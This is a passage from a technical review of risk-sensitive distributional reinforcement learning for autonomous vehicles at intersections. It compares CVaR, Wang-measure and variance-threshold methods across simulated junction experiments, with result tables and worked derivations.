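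First, however, they had to decide how to describe the traffic to the network. They compared six descriptions in a right turn with a single aggressive driver, using a DQN each time:

| Input to the network | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Positions and speeds | 9.8% | 4.53 s |
| The same, plus a flag for whether each vehicle is present | 2.6% | 4.70 s |
| Positions and velocities relative to the turning car | 23.8% | 3.31 s |
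| The same, plus the turning car's own state | 1.4% | 4.06 s |
| Distance, orientation, speed and time to collision | 31.9% | 3.24 s |
| Distance, signed speed and lane | 2.6% | 4.79 s |

The researchers did not run significance tests on this comparison, but the differences are very large. Adding the turning car's own state to the input reduced collisions from 23.8 to 1.4 percent, probably because relative positions alone do not show where the car is in the junction. The main experiment uses this expanded input. The choice of input changed the collision rate by up to 30 percentage points, whereas the second step later changed it by about one.

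QR-DQN trained smoothly in both kinds of traffic, but the DQN did not. In the paper's example, a left turn with two cars, the DQN's success rate in mixed traffic began to fluctuate strongly after about two million training steps.

A coarse search led to $\alpha = 0.7$ for CVaR and $\beta = -0.2$ for the Wang measure. In that search, CVaR was fairly robust to changes in $\alpha$, but the Wang measure was very sensitive to changes in $\beta$.

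### How the comparison works

Each method then drove the same 10,000 test episodes per scenario, 40,000 in all for each kind of traffic. An episode specifies the starting positions and speeds of all cars and the type of the other drivers. Bernhard and colleagues used the best-performing version of each network from its training. They defined crossing time as the time to reach the end of the turning lane, averaged over successful runs only, so a car that waits forever adds to the timeouts but does not affect the average.

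Identical episodes also allow paired significance tests. Bernhard and colleagues first compared collisions across all methods with Cochran's Q, then compared pairs of methods with the McNemar test. The McNemar test counts only the episodes in which exactly one of the two methods crashed, because the others give no evidence about which is safer. If the two were equally safe, each would crash in about half of the counted episodes. For crossing times, they used a repeated-measures analysis of variance followed by paired t-tests. They used a 95 percent confidence level and applied the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each pair when there are many pairs to test. These tests account for chance in the selection of test episodes but not in the training of the network.

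### Results averaged over the four scenarios

| Other drivers | Method | Collisions | Timeouts | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | DQN | 6.98% | 24.75% | 7.45 s |
| Mixed | QR-DQN alone | 1.68% | 0% | 5.16 s |
| Mixed | QR-DQN with CVaR | 0.70% | 0% | 6.19 s |
| All aggressive | DQN | 3.09% | 0% | 6.12 s |
| All aggressive | QR-DQN alone | 2.10% | 0% | 5.27 s |
| All aggressive | QR-DQN with CVaR | 1.18% | 0% | 5.43 s |

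QR-DQN alone and QR-DQN with CVaR use the same network, so comparing them isolates the effect of the second step. In mixed traffic, the rates correspond to 672 collisions without CVaR and 280 with it, a reduction of 58 percent. Bernhard and colleagues found the improvement statistically significant. With only aggressive drivers, collisions fell by 44 percent and crossings took 0.16 seconds longer.

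The DQN did much worse in mixed traffic, where it crashed in about one run in 14 and timed out in almost a quarter. Bernhard and colleagues attribute the timeouts to a local minimum, meaning training had settled on a poor policy that small adjustments could not improve. They don't break down the DQN's results by scenario, but its average timeout rate of 24.75 percent over four scenarios would result if the car timed out in 99 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the others.

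In mixed traffic, the collision rate falls from 6.98 percent with the DQN to 0.70 percent with the complete system. Of that drop of 6.3 percentage points, 5.3 come from training with return distributions and only 1.0 from using them to assess risk. Comparing only these two systems would therefore greatly overstate the effect of risk assessment.

### One scenario causes almost all the delay

For mixed traffic, the paper also gives the results of each scenario:

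| Scenario | Score | Collisions | Timeouts | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn, two cars | average | 2.90% | 0% | 3.57 s |
| | CVaR | 1.64% | 0% | 3.67 s |
| | Wang | 1.59% | 0% | 3.70 s |
| Left turn, two cars | average | 0.61% | 0% | 4.76 s |
| | CVaR | 0.08% | 0% | 4.84 s |
| | Wang | 0.09% | 0% | 4.88 s |
| Left turn, four cars | average | 2.06% | 0% | 5.34 s |
| | CVaR | 1.08% | 0% | 5.43 s |
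| | Wang | 0.88% | 0% | 5.46 s |
| Right turn, platoon | average | 1.15% | 0% | 6.98 s |
| | CVaR | 0.00% | 0% | 10.83 s |
| | Wang | – | 100% | – |

In the first three scenarios, CVaR halves the mean collision rate, from 1.86 to 0.93 percent, and adds only 0.09 seconds to the crossing. The left turn with two cars improves most, from 61 collisions in 10,000 runs to 8. In the platoon scenario, CVaR eliminates all 115 collisions, but the crossing takes 3.85 seconds longer. This scenario accounts for 93 percent of the average delay and 29 percent of the avoided collisions.

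Bernhard and colleagues report that the car waits longer at the intersection entrance when it faces the platoon. It crosses in every run, but takes 10.83 seconds on average, not far below the 14-second limit. With a ten-second limit, many of these runs would have timed out.

The Wang measure left the car waiting in all 10,000 platoon runs. In the other three scenarios, it performed about as well as CVaR, with no statistically significant difference between the two. Because a car that never enters the intersection has no collisions there, the Wang measure's average collision rate over all four scenarios would be 0.64 percent, slightly lower than CVaR's. Ranking the methods by collision rate alone would therefore put the Wang measure first, even though it fails a quarter of its tasks.

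The platoon failure is also hard to reconcile with the parameter search. Bernhard and colleagues write that the Wang measure began to produce conservative driving at $\beta$ below −0.4, yet at −0.2 the car already failed to cross in every platoon run. They averaged performance over all scenarios, but a timeout rate of 25 percent should have been visible even in the average. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

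### What a collision costs in waiting time

CVaR adds much more driving time per avoided collision in the platoon scenario than in the other three. In the three scenarios without a platoon, it adds about 2,700 seconds over 30,000 runs and prevents 277 collisions, or roughly 10 seconds per avoided collision. In the platoon scenario, it adds about 335 seconds per avoided collision, spread over about 87 crossings.

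Most people would wait five and a half minutes to avoid a crash, but the reward function penalizes that wait more than the crash. It deducts 5 points per 0.2 seconds, so a wait of 335 seconds loses about 8,400 points before discounting, compared with 1,000 for a collision. Discounting reduces both penalties, but the one for waiting remains larger. The platoon car therefore does worse with CVaR on the measure that the network learned to maximize, although a passenger might well prefer it. The reward function treats a collision as equivalent to 40 seconds of delay, which is too little for any real road.

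In the other three scenarios, by contrast, ten seconds reduce the return by about 240 points, much less than a collision does. Choosing by CVaR therefore gives a higher average return than choosing by average return. This should not happen if the network's estimates are right, because no rule can achieve a higher average return than a policy that maximizes it. It is likely that the estimated averages contained errors and that CVaR happened to correct some of the resulting decisions.

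The runs with only aggressive drivers support this explanation, because the other cars behave deterministically and their type is known. If the network's input determines what happens next, the correct return distribution for each action is a single value, and CVaR equals the average for any $\alpha$. With perfectly learned distributions, the second step would then have no effect, yet it prevented 44 percent of the collisions. Bernhard and colleagues write that the learned distributions in this case represent only the model's own uncertainty, for example from too little exploration during training. If an action's estimated return varies for that reason, the network may have learned that action poorly, and CVaR gives it a lower score.

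The second step seems to reduce collisions both by making the car more careful about drivers who may not brake and by compensating for some of the network's mistakes. The experiment doesn't separate these effects in mixed traffic. The second effect is less dependable in other situations, because a network's errors may not show up as a wide distribution.

### One right turn in detail

The other drivers were passive in the right turn described earlier, where a milder acceleration after 1.2 seconds kept the car from crashing. The car also crashed in this episode when it used the DQN, but it crossed safely with both CVaR and the Wang measure.

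At the start, braking scores best on both average return and CVaR because the other three accelerations have long tails of bad returns. The car is standing still, so braking makes it roll back slightly. The reward function doesn't penalize this, and the paper leaves comfort to later work.

After 1.2 seconds, the good outcomes of the different accelerations are nearly the same, and the accelerations differ mainly in how bad their unlikely outcomes are. The strongest acceleration has the highest average return because its good outcomes are likely enough to outweigh the bad ones, but CVaR gives the bad outcomes enough weight to reverse the choice.

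Choosing 2 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² once changes the car's speed by only 0.6 m/s and its position by 6 cm in the 0.2 seconds before the next decision. To prevent a crash, the car probably had to choose the milder acceleration several times in a row. If it did so from 1.2 to 2.8 seconds, when 5 m/s² is again the better choice by both scores, it would end up almost 4 m behind where it would have been at 5 m/s², which is enough to turn a crash into a near miss.

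The axes on the plots of the return distributions for these moments end at about −200 to −250, but a collision three seconds ahead should give a return of about −540. Either the plots cut off the worst outcomes, or the network represented a small chance of a very bad return as a larger chance of a moderately bad one. In the second case, the tail would still indicate danger, but nobody could read a collision probability from it.

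The episode illustrates how the method can work, not how often it does. It was chosen because the methods ended differently. Among the right turns with two cars, episodes where only the average-based choice crashed outnumbered those where only CVaR did by 126. The paper does not give either count, so CVaR may also have caused some crashes that the policy alone avoided.

### Limits of the experiment

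In each episode, the other drivers were either all passive or all aggressive. This made the junction easier to read than real traffic, because one car's reaction revealed the type of all the others. The authors planned to add drivers with random behavior later. Each network also drove only in the scenario and mix of drivers it had trained on. If 80% of drivers were aggressive instead of 50%, the stored distributions would understate the risk of pulling out, and CVaR would be calculated from the wrong probabilities. The car also knew the exact position and speed of every other vehicle, and it could only speed up or slow down along its path.

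The paper reports only one setting for each risk measure, so it does not show how collisions and crossing time change with $\alpha$. A value of 0.9 might have avoided most of the waiting at the platoon, and 0.3 might have prevented more of the remaining collisions in the other scenarios. The coarse search covered all scenarios together, so it could not find a separate value for each, although the authors claim that being able to adapt the risk measure to the traffic is an advantage of their approach.

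With CVaR, the car still crashed about once in 143 crossings in mixed traffic, which is far too often for any road. Bernhard and colleagues suggest studying other parameter values and the influence of epistemic uncertainty, and adding a search process to the learned policy. They also mention earlier work in which explicit safety rules blocked dangerous actions and a car had no collisions at an intersection with two other participants. They object that this approach ignores how the other participants react to one another and scales poorly to more complex scenarios.

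*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) reported a less favorable result in a different simulator, the widely used CARLA. A trained program drove there, choosing its actions either by the average or by a low quantile of the return, a form of value at risk. Using the quantile improved almost every safety measure, but collisions with other cars became more frequent, though their impact was half as strong. The test used another learning algorithm and a risk measure that does not reflect how bad the worst outcomes are, so it does not contradict the result at the T-junction. But it shows that a cautious score can improve safety overall and still increase the type of collision that matters most at a junction.

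The first author later moved away from risk scores of this kind. In the doctoral dissertation *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bernhard (2022) argues that a risk limit becomes hard to interpret when a single return adds up many positive and negative rewards. At the T-junction, for instance, $\alpha = 0.7$ does not specify a collision rate, which one can find only by running the simulation. The dissertation's method instead lets the designer specify the share of driving time during which the car may come closer to others than a defined safety distance, and it uses a tree search to find actions that respect this limit. The dissertation draws on the 2019 experiment to compare network inputs.

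The 2019 paper also acknowledges that a car may make inconsistent decisions from one moment to the next if risk plays no part in its training. Kamran and colleagues later trained an implicit quantile network with a new random value of $\alpha$ in every episode, so that it encountered cautious and less cautious driving before the designer chose a level of caution. Their experiment cannot show whether such training prevents collisions, because a separate safety layer replaced every unsafe action and none of their policies crashed.

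## Why risk scores from a risk-neutral policy can mislead

The outcome of an action depends on what the car does next. QR-DQN learns distributions that assume the car drives risk-neutrally after that action, but in a two-step design the car applies CVaR again 0.2 seconds later and at every later decision. Each score is therefore for a policy that is cautious for one step and risk-neutral for the rest of the turn, which is not the policy the car follows.

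This error can make a score too low or too high. Suppose the car could creep forward, and the risk-neutral policy would then squeeze into a tight gap. The stored distribution for creeping forward includes the collisions in that gap. The cautious car would brake instead, so the score is too low. The score for waiting can be too high because the distribution assumes the car will take the next gap that looks good on average, which the cautious car may also refuse.

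The mismatch matters little where the two policies mostly choose the same actions. In the 2019 experiment, CVaR barely changed the crossing time in the three scenarios without a platoon, so the stored distributions were probably nearly correct in those scenarios. They were probably much less accurate in front of the platoon, where the car waited much longer.

### A counterexample with two decisions

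Hoel and colleagues use a small example to argue that the procedure can lead to arbitrary decisions. In state $s_1$, action $a_2$ ends the episode with a return of 0, while $a_1$ earns 1 and leads to state $s_2$. In $s_2$, $a_2$ adds nothing, so the total is 1 for certain, while $a_1$ adds 4 or −2 with equal probability, for a total of 5 or −1. For a car, $s_1$ might be the stop line and $a_1$ in that state a slow roll forward, after which the car can either stop again or risk entering a gap in traffic.

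The gamble has the higher average, so a risk-neutral policy takes it. The stored distribution for $a_1$ in $s_1$ is therefore 5 or −1, and for $\alpha$ of at least 0.5 its CVaR is

$$\frac{0.5 \times (-1) + (\alpha - 0.5) \times 5}{\alpha} = 5 - \frac{3}{\alpha}$$

This falls below 0, the score of $a_2$, when $\alpha$ is less than 0.6. In $s_2$, the gamble's CVaR is $4 - 3/\alpha$, which falls below 0 when $\alpha$ is less than 0.75.

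| $\alpha$ | Score of $a_1$ in $s_1$ | What the two-step rule does | Its return | Return of a consistent CVaR policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | continues, then gambles | 5 or −1 | 5 or −1 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | continues, then plays safe | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | stops at once | 0 | 1 |

At 0.5, the two-step rule rejects a certain return of 1 to avoid a gamble that it would have rejected anyway. Bernhard and colleagues used 0.7, which is in the range where the rule works in this example, between 0.6 and 0.75. Other rewards would change that range, so the example does not show that 0.7 is safe in general.

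Hoel and colleagues conclude that a network needs retraining for each value of $\alpha$. They also propose adding caution after training. The car follows the risk-neutral policy unless the variance of its return exceeds a threshold, in which case it takes a predefined backup action, such as stopping before the intersection. A designer can tune the threshold without retraining.

But that variance also comes from risk-neutral distributions, so the mismatch remains. In the counterexample, the return of $a_1$ has a variance of 9 in both states. If the backup action is $a_2$, a threshold above 9 leads to the gamble and a threshold below 9 leads to a return of 0. No threshold gives the certain return of 1, which CVaR at 0.7 achieves.

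Bernhard and colleagues accept the inconsistency so that they can change the risk measure on the road. Their results partly support this choice, since collisions fell despite the inconsistency. But they did not train a network with CVaR at the same junction, so their experiment does not show how much better a consistent policy would have done.

### When a cautious car never sets off

A calculation using Bernhard and colleagues' rewards suggests that the car stood in front of the platoon until time ran out for a reason other than the mismatch. They do not analyze this behavior themselves.

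Suppose the traffic looks the same at every decision, and let $C$ be the risk-adjusted value of crossing now. If the risk-neutral policy would cross at the next step, the stored distribution for waiting is the distribution for crossing, multiplied by 0.95 and lowered by 5. CVaR and the Wang measure scale and shift in the same way, so the score for waiting is $-5 + 0.95\,C$. It beats the score for crossing when

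$$-5 + 0.95\,C > C, \qquad \text{that is, when } C < -100$$

A car that never crosses loses 5 points at every step, for a discounted total of $-5/(1-0.95) = -100$. The car therefore stays put exactly when never crossing is worth more than crossing under its risk measure. At every step, the score is calculated as if the car will cross at the next step, but it never does. The decision is still consistent with the risk measure, and a policy trained from the start to maximize CVaR would also stay put.

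For example, suppose a successful crossing returns −26 and a collision −670, as in the earlier junction example, and the collision probability is 10 percent. The average return is about −90, so the policy alone pulls out. The CVaR at 0.7 is −118, and waiting scores slightly higher, at −117, so the car waits. With these returns, the car would wait forever at any collision probability between about 8 and 11 percent, although the policy alone would go.

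The reward function causes this. Discounting limits the total penalty for waiting to 100 points, however long the car waits, while the penalty for an immediate collision is 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit would be 500 points. Hoel and colleagues do not penalize waiting, so under their rewards the car keeps waiting in an unchanging situation whenever $C$ is below 0.

This may partly explain why the Wang measure failed at the platoon, but it does not explain why CVaR succeeded. With the same two returns, the Wang measure at −0.2 also reaches −100 at a collision probability of about 8 percent. Errors in the network could account for the difference, because the scores for waiting and crossing are often close. If crossing is worth −60 and waiting −62, an error of just over two points reverses the choice. The network repeats the error as long as its input stays the same.

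Such errors are also more likely for a cautious car. A policy that crosses early seldom waits at the line for ten seconds during training, so the network has few examples of that situation. A cautious car waits longer, so it relies on the estimates that received the least training.

### Static and dynamic CVaR

Training with the risk measure, as Hoel and colleagues recommend, requires deciding what the car should maximize. *Static* CVaR applies the measure once, to the return of the whole episode. At $\alpha = 0.2$, it is the average over the worst fifth of all crossings. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) calls static measures often more intuitive to interpret. *Dynamic* CVaR applies the measure at every step to the value of the next one:

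$$D(s,a) = \text{CVaR}_\alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} D(s',a')\right]$$

Dynamic CVaR is *time-consistent*. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) explains that under a time-consistent measure, if one future outcome is less risky than another at some time step, it is not more risky at any other. A car that plans to refuse a gap later will therefore still refuse it when the time comes. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) recalls a proof that, under a few basic conditions, every time-consistent measure must have the same step-by-step form as dynamic CVaR.

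The two versions can give very different results. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) gives small examples in symbols, and the numbers below are filled in for illustration. A run returns 0 if two mishaps occur in a row and 1 otherwise. Each mishap has a probability of 0.3, so both occur in 9 percent of runs. The level $\alpha$ is 0.2.

Before the run, the program can decline it and take a certain 0.05 instead. The worst 20 percent of runs consist of 9 percentage points of failures and 11 of successes, so the run's static CVaR is 0.55, and the program should accept the run. The dynamic CVaR calculation starts from the state after one mishap. The worst 20 percent of continuations from that state all fail, so its value is 0. Since the state has a probability of 0.3, it also fills the worst 20 percent at the start, and the run's dynamic CVaR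 is 0. By that measure, the program should take the 0.05.

A program that scores stored distributions by CVaR takes the run, which agrees with static CVaR. Suppose instead that the offer of 0.05 comes only after the first mishap. The worst fifth of the remaining distribution is then all failures, so the program accepts the offer. This agrees with dynamic CVaR, but it lowers the static CVaR of the whole run from 0.55 to 0.05. The rule maximizes static CVaR in the first case and dynamic CVaR in the second, so it does not reliably maximize either.

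Dabney and colleagues proposed the rule for IQN that Lim and Malik criticize. It uses CVaR to choose the next action during training as well. Lim and Malik proved that such training can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither kind of CVaR. Training with the risk measure therefore removes the mismatch that Hoel and colleagues describe but does not guarantee the best policy. A two-step design would make the same choices in these two examples because each contains only one decision.

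The program chooses wrongly after the first mishap because it keeps the level at 0.2. Only 30 percent of all runs reach that point, so the worst 20 percent of all runs correspond to the worst two thirds of the runs that reach it. At a level of 0.67, the remaining gamble has a CVaR of 0.55, and the program rightly continues. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the level of risk aversion under a static measure changes with the path observed so far.

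Dynamic CVaR keeps the level fixed, but *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), a thesis, points out that it compounds the risk of poor outcomes at every step. At $\alpha = 0.7$, it multiplies the probability of a collision by 1.43 if the collision requires one unlikely event, by 2.04 if it requires two in succession, and by about 1,250 if it requires twenty in a row, one at each decision of a four-second turn. The degree of caution at a given $\alpha$ therefore depends on the kind of danger and on the interval between decisions. Lim and Malik add that dynamic CVaR can also be too optimistic.

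### Keeping track of a threshold

A policy that maximizes static CVaR may need to use past events as well as the current state. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that most existing methods search only among policies that use just the current state, which is not sufficient.

Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that a single extra number is enough memory. Their method starts from another way to write CVaR:

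$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_b \left\{ b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(b - Z)^+\right] \right\}$$

The term $(b-Z)^+$ is the shortfall, the amount by which a return falls below the threshold $b$, or zero if the return is above $b$. The best threshold is the quantile of the return at level $\alpha$. For a fixed threshold, maximizing CVaR means minimizing the average shortfall, which ordinary reinforcement learning can do if the threshold is part of the state. After each reward $r$, the threshold for the rest of the episode becomes $(b - r)/\gamma$. The method alternates between finding the best policy for a threshold and resetting the threshold to the $\alpha$-quantile of that policy's return.

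In the example with two mishaps, the threshold is 1, because more than 80 percent of runs return 1. After one mishap, continuing has an average shortfall of 0.3 and taking the offer a shortfall of 0.95, so the program correctly continues.

Learning this directly takes a lot of data, since the program may have to encounter the same situation under many different thresholds. Lim and Malik therefore store a single return distribution per state and action and use the threshold only to choose among actions, both while driving the policy and when computing training targets. This adds little computation at decision time. With 200 quantiles, the program averages the shortfalls instead of averaging the lowest 140 values.

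Lim and Malik proved that the correct distributions are a stable solution of this modified training rule if a policy that needs no memory is optimal for static CVaR and some further conditions hold. Whether training always reaches that solution is an open question. The threshold alone would not fix a two-step design either. In the counterexample of Hoel and colleagues, the program still chooses its action in $s_1$ using risk-neutral distributions, and below 0.6 it still stops at once.

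One simple task in the experiments has three decisions in a row, each between a risky action, whose reward has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a steady action, with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the steady action has the higher CVaR for the last decision considered by itself, 0.60 against 0.50. Over all three decisions, good and bad outcomes partly cancel, and three risky actions have a CVaR of 1.93, against 1.86 for three steady ones. The usual rule still ends up choosing three steady actions. A two-step rule would take the risky action twice and then the steady one, which also gives 1.86. The loss of 0.07 is small, and training with CVaR would not have reduced it in this case.

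Lim and Malik report that their method beat the usual rule at every level they tested in this task. It also did better at deciding when to exercise stock options, on both simulated prices and real prices from 2016 to 2019, especially at low $\alpha$. In the Atari game *Asterix*, with three training runs and $\alpha = 0.25$, the usual rule did worse than a risk-neutral policy on CVaR, the measure it was meant to improve. Their method did better than both. Lim and Malik caution that longer training might change the *Asterix* results. None of the tasks involved driving.

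### Is static CVaR right for a car?

The junction rewards give a reason to doubt it, because a car that follows static CVaR would become risk-neutral simply by waiting a long time. Suppose the threshold starts at −74, the return of an eight-second crossing. Each step of waiting changes the threshold from $b$ to $(b+5)/0.95$, so after six seconds it reaches about +21. Even a three-second crossing from that point returns about −5, so every realistic outcome falls below the threshold, and minimizing the average shortfall is the same as maximizing the average return.

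This makes sense for an investor who cares only about the final balance. On a road, the danger to other drivers does not depend on how long the car has waited, so a designer may well prefer the same caution at every decision. In that respect, Bernhard and colleagues' rule is better than the static optimum, though it still scores actions with the wrong distributions.

Some measures avoid the conflict. Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026), in *Distributional Deep Hedging*, study how a trader should offset the risk of a financial contract. They learn the distribution of profits and losses first and apply the risk preference afterwards, much as in a two-step design. Among the preferences they consider, which include CVaR and the Wang measure, only the average and the *entropic utility* have a Bellman equation that doesn't need the profit so far. The entropic utility is

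$$U_\lambda(Z) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda Z}\right]$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means more caution. Its static and dynamic versions coincide. Cherrat and colleagues do not discount, however. With the junction's discount factor, $\lambda$ would have to shrink by 5 percent at every step to keep the two versions equal.

In their experiments, one network trained without any risk preference could be used to plan under preferences chosen later. The distribution can therefore be useful after the preference changes, as Bernhard and colleagues had hoped. But hedging is easier than driving through a junction in one important way, because the trader's actions do not affect the market, while other drivers respond to the car.

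*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) gives limited support for assuming risk-neutral behavior later on. It proves that, for smooth utility functions and under certain conditions, a discounted problem becomes risk-neutral in the distant future. A policy can then follow its risk preference up to a planning horizon and make risk-neutral choices afterwards, with a bound on the resulting loss. This result does not cover the two-step score, because the score makes the switch after a single 0.2-second step and uses CVaR, which is not a smooth utility.

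### Networks that take the risk level as an input

Retraining for every $\alpha$ would remove the main practical advantage of a two-step design. A network can instead receive the risk level as an input and learn a policy for each level in one training run, as Kamran and colleagues did with random values of $\alpha$. The distribution for $\alpha = 0.5$ then describes a car that will keep driving at that risk level, which removes the mismatch. In the counterexample, such a network would learn that $a_1$ leads to 1 with certainty at $\alpha = 0.5$.

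*Risk-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo, Park and Woo, 2024) extends this from a single number to almost any weighting of the quantiles. GRIPS, their system, uses a second network to compress a risk measure into a short list of numbers. In each training episode, the policy acts under a randomly generated measure, and the program draws new measures when it updates the networks. It leaves out extremely optimistic measures, which can disrupt training. After training, a user can specify a measure such as CVaR at 0.5, and the policy adapts without further learning.

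In one of their tests, a simulated small self-driving car steered and accelerated using camera images and earned rewards for keeping to its route. GRIPS scored 16 to 54 percent higher than IQN networks trained separately for each risk measure. Yoo and colleagues attribute such gains to exploration, because the random risk measures expose the policy to more varied situations. The results for simulated walking robots fit this explanation, since GRIPS and an earlier risk-conditioned method scored about 24 percent below IQN in the simplest task but about 53 percent above it in the most complex one.

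The car test also shows that a risk measure controls safety only loosely. Under the same measure, IQN and the earlier risk-conditioned method had similar scores but very different collision rates. The reward was for following the route, so scoring actions cautiously mainly guarded against leaving it.

GRIPS still reapplies the same risk measure in every state, so Lim and Malik's objection remains, even though the distributions now come from the right policy.

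A car that can change its risk level also needs a rule for when to change it. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a policy that sets the level at every step based on how unfamiliar the situation is. To measure this, one network is trained to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. Its predictions are worse in situations unlike those in training, so the policy acts more cautiously when the error is large. In several simulated locomotion tasks, this reduced failures by up to a factor of seven compared with policies that used a fixed risk level or none.

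This is the best evidence here for the flexibility that Bernhard and colleagues value, though it comes from mobile robots rather than traffic. Changing the risk level also brings back a version of the mismatch, because a distribution learned for one level no longer describes the car's future driving after the change. The scores could account for this only if the network learned how the risk level will vary.

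## How much crossing time a lower collision rate costs

The 2019 experiment left open how crossing time changes as a car becomes more cautious. Hoel and colleagues varied the degree of caution at the same simulated intersection, either by applying a rule on top of a risk-neutral network while the vehicle drove or by training the network with CVaR from the start. Their results show how much longer crossing takes with each further reduction in collisions, and whether retraining is worthwhile.

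### A truck that other drivers ignore

The tests ran in the traffic simulator SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility). A 12 m long truck starts 200 m from an intersection at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and has to yield to crossing traffic. Objects near the road block part of its view. Cars enter at random from both sides, on average one every ten seconds in the sparse scenario and one every two seconds in the dense one. Each car has a desired speed between 10 and 15 m/s and either goes straight or turns right.

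SUMO's drivers normally brake for a vehicle that fails to yield. Hoel and colleagues made them ignore the truck so that more collisions would make the differences between policies clearer. The collision rates are useful for comparing methods, but they overstate how often the truck would crash among ordinary SUMO drivers.

Once per second, the network chooses one of three actions. "Go" brings the truck up to its desired speed, "cruise" keeps the current speed, and "stop" brings it to a halt at the line, or brakes as hard as possible if it has already passed the line. The reward is 10 points for crossing and −10 for a collision or for coming very close to another vehicle. Waiting has no direct penalty, so the only incentive to cross sooner is the discount factor of 0.95 per second, which shrinks the reward for a later crossing.

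Hoel and colleagues trained each network five times with different random seeds and tested all of them on the same 1,000 episodes, each limited to 100 seconds. They define crossing time as the average duration of an episode, so a timeout counts as 100 seconds. The 2019 experiment averaged over successful runs only, so the two studies' crossing times are not directly comparable.

### Stopping when the return varies too much

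The decision-time rule is the variance threshold with a backup action, applied to an implicit quantile network with risk-neutral training. Every second, the program does the following:

1. It finds the action with the highest average return.
2. It computes the variance of that action's return from 32 evenly spaced quantiles.
3. If the variance is below a threshold, the truck executes the action.
4. Otherwise, a backup policy takes over. It chooses "stop" if the truck can still stop before the intersection, and the network's own action if it cannot.

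Without the exception in the last step, the truck could stop in the middle of the intersection and cause more collisions. At 15 m/s, with a braking limit of 3 m/s², it needs about 38 m to stop, so the rule has to detect the danger while the truck is at least that far from the intersection.

In one test situation, the truck is creeping forward at 1 m/s while a car approaches from the left. The car has slowed behind another car that turned right, which makes it look as if it will turn too. "Go" has the highest average return, but its return distribution includes a small chance of a collision and has a variance of 12.0. If the variance threshold is below 12.0, the truck stops and avoids the crash.

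The paper states the thresholds as standard deviations, from 4.0 down to 1.0. With these rewards, a crossing that takes five more seconds returns about 7.7, and a collision three seconds ahead returns about −8.6. If those are the only possible outcomes, the threshold works like a limit on the probability of a collision, and thresholds of 4, 3, 2 and 1 correspond to limits of roughly 6, 3.5, 1.5 and 0.4 percent.

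In practice the correspondence is less exact. The lowest of the 32 quantiles is at a level of about 0.03, so even a perfectly learned set of quantiles would not reflect a 2 percent chance of collision. The rule can react to such a small risk only if the network smooths its estimates, so that the possible collision also lowers the quantiles at higher levels. Harmless delays also add to the variance. If an action is equally likely to return 7.7 or, after another 15 seconds of waiting, 3.6, the standard deviation of its return is 2.1, and a threshold of 2 would stop the truck even though it is in no danger.

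### The price of each avoided collision

In dense traffic, the risk-neutral network alone collided in 1.7 percent of episodes and took 33.0 seconds on average. The last column of the table shows the added driving time per avoided collision for each step to the next stricter setting.

| Method | Setting | Collisions | Crossing time | Added time per avoided collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | – | 1.7% | 33.0 s | – |
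| Variance rule | 4.0 | 0.9% | 33.5 s | 1 minute |
| | 3.0 | 0.5% | 34.7 s | 5 minutes |
| | 2.0 | 0.2% | 39.2 s | 25 minutes |
| | 1.0 | 0.0% | 61.2 s | 3 hours |
| CVaR training | α = 0.75 | 1.0% | 34.2 s | 3 minutes |
| | α = 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s | 12 minutes |
| | α = 0.25 | 0.4% | 40.6 s | 30 minutes |
| | α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s | 37 minutes |

With both methods, the crossing time added per avoided collision rises steeply as the collision rate falls. With the variance rule, avoiding the first eight collisions per 1,000 crossings adds half a second to each crossing. The final reduction, of two more per 1,000, adds another 22 seconds per crossing, so 500 trucks each have to wait that much longer to prevent one crash. The figures for the strictest settings are rough, because they depend on two or three collisions per 1,000 episodes and the rates varied by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points between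 seeds.

Preventing a crash is still well worth three hours of driving time, so the steep end of the curve does not by itself justify accepting a higher collision rate. It does justify looking for a better method, since most of the waiting added at the strictest setting probably happens in situations that would have ended safely.

The rule did at least as well as CVaR training. At a collision rate of 0.2 percent, the truck took 39.2 seconds to cross with the rule and 45.0 seconds with CVaR training, a difference much larger than the variation between seeds. The truck was also faster with the rule at a collision rate of around 0.5 percent, and the two methods were about equal at around 1 percent. Hoel and colleagues conclude only that the two methods achieve similar results.

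The rule may do well because it leaves the policy unchanged wherever the variance is low, and because it is given the fact that stopping before the intersection is safe, which the network has to learn. As Hoel and colleagues note, the rule only works in tasks with a suitable backup policy, whereas CVaR training doesn't need one.

Their objection to the 2019 risk scores also partly applies to this rule. A hundred meters before the intersection, for example, the variance of "go" includes collisions that the rule would later prevent by stopping the truck. This error usually makes the rule too cautious, so it lengthens crossing times rather than causing collisions, and it may explain part of the long wait at the strictest threshold.

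Some of the improvement in dense traffic came from better training, not risk assessment. A DQN collided in 4.0 percent of episodes, with a crossing time of 31.7 seconds, so learning return distributions prevented more collisions than applying the rule after training did at any setting. The same was true in the 2019 experiment.

### Slowing down where the view is blocked

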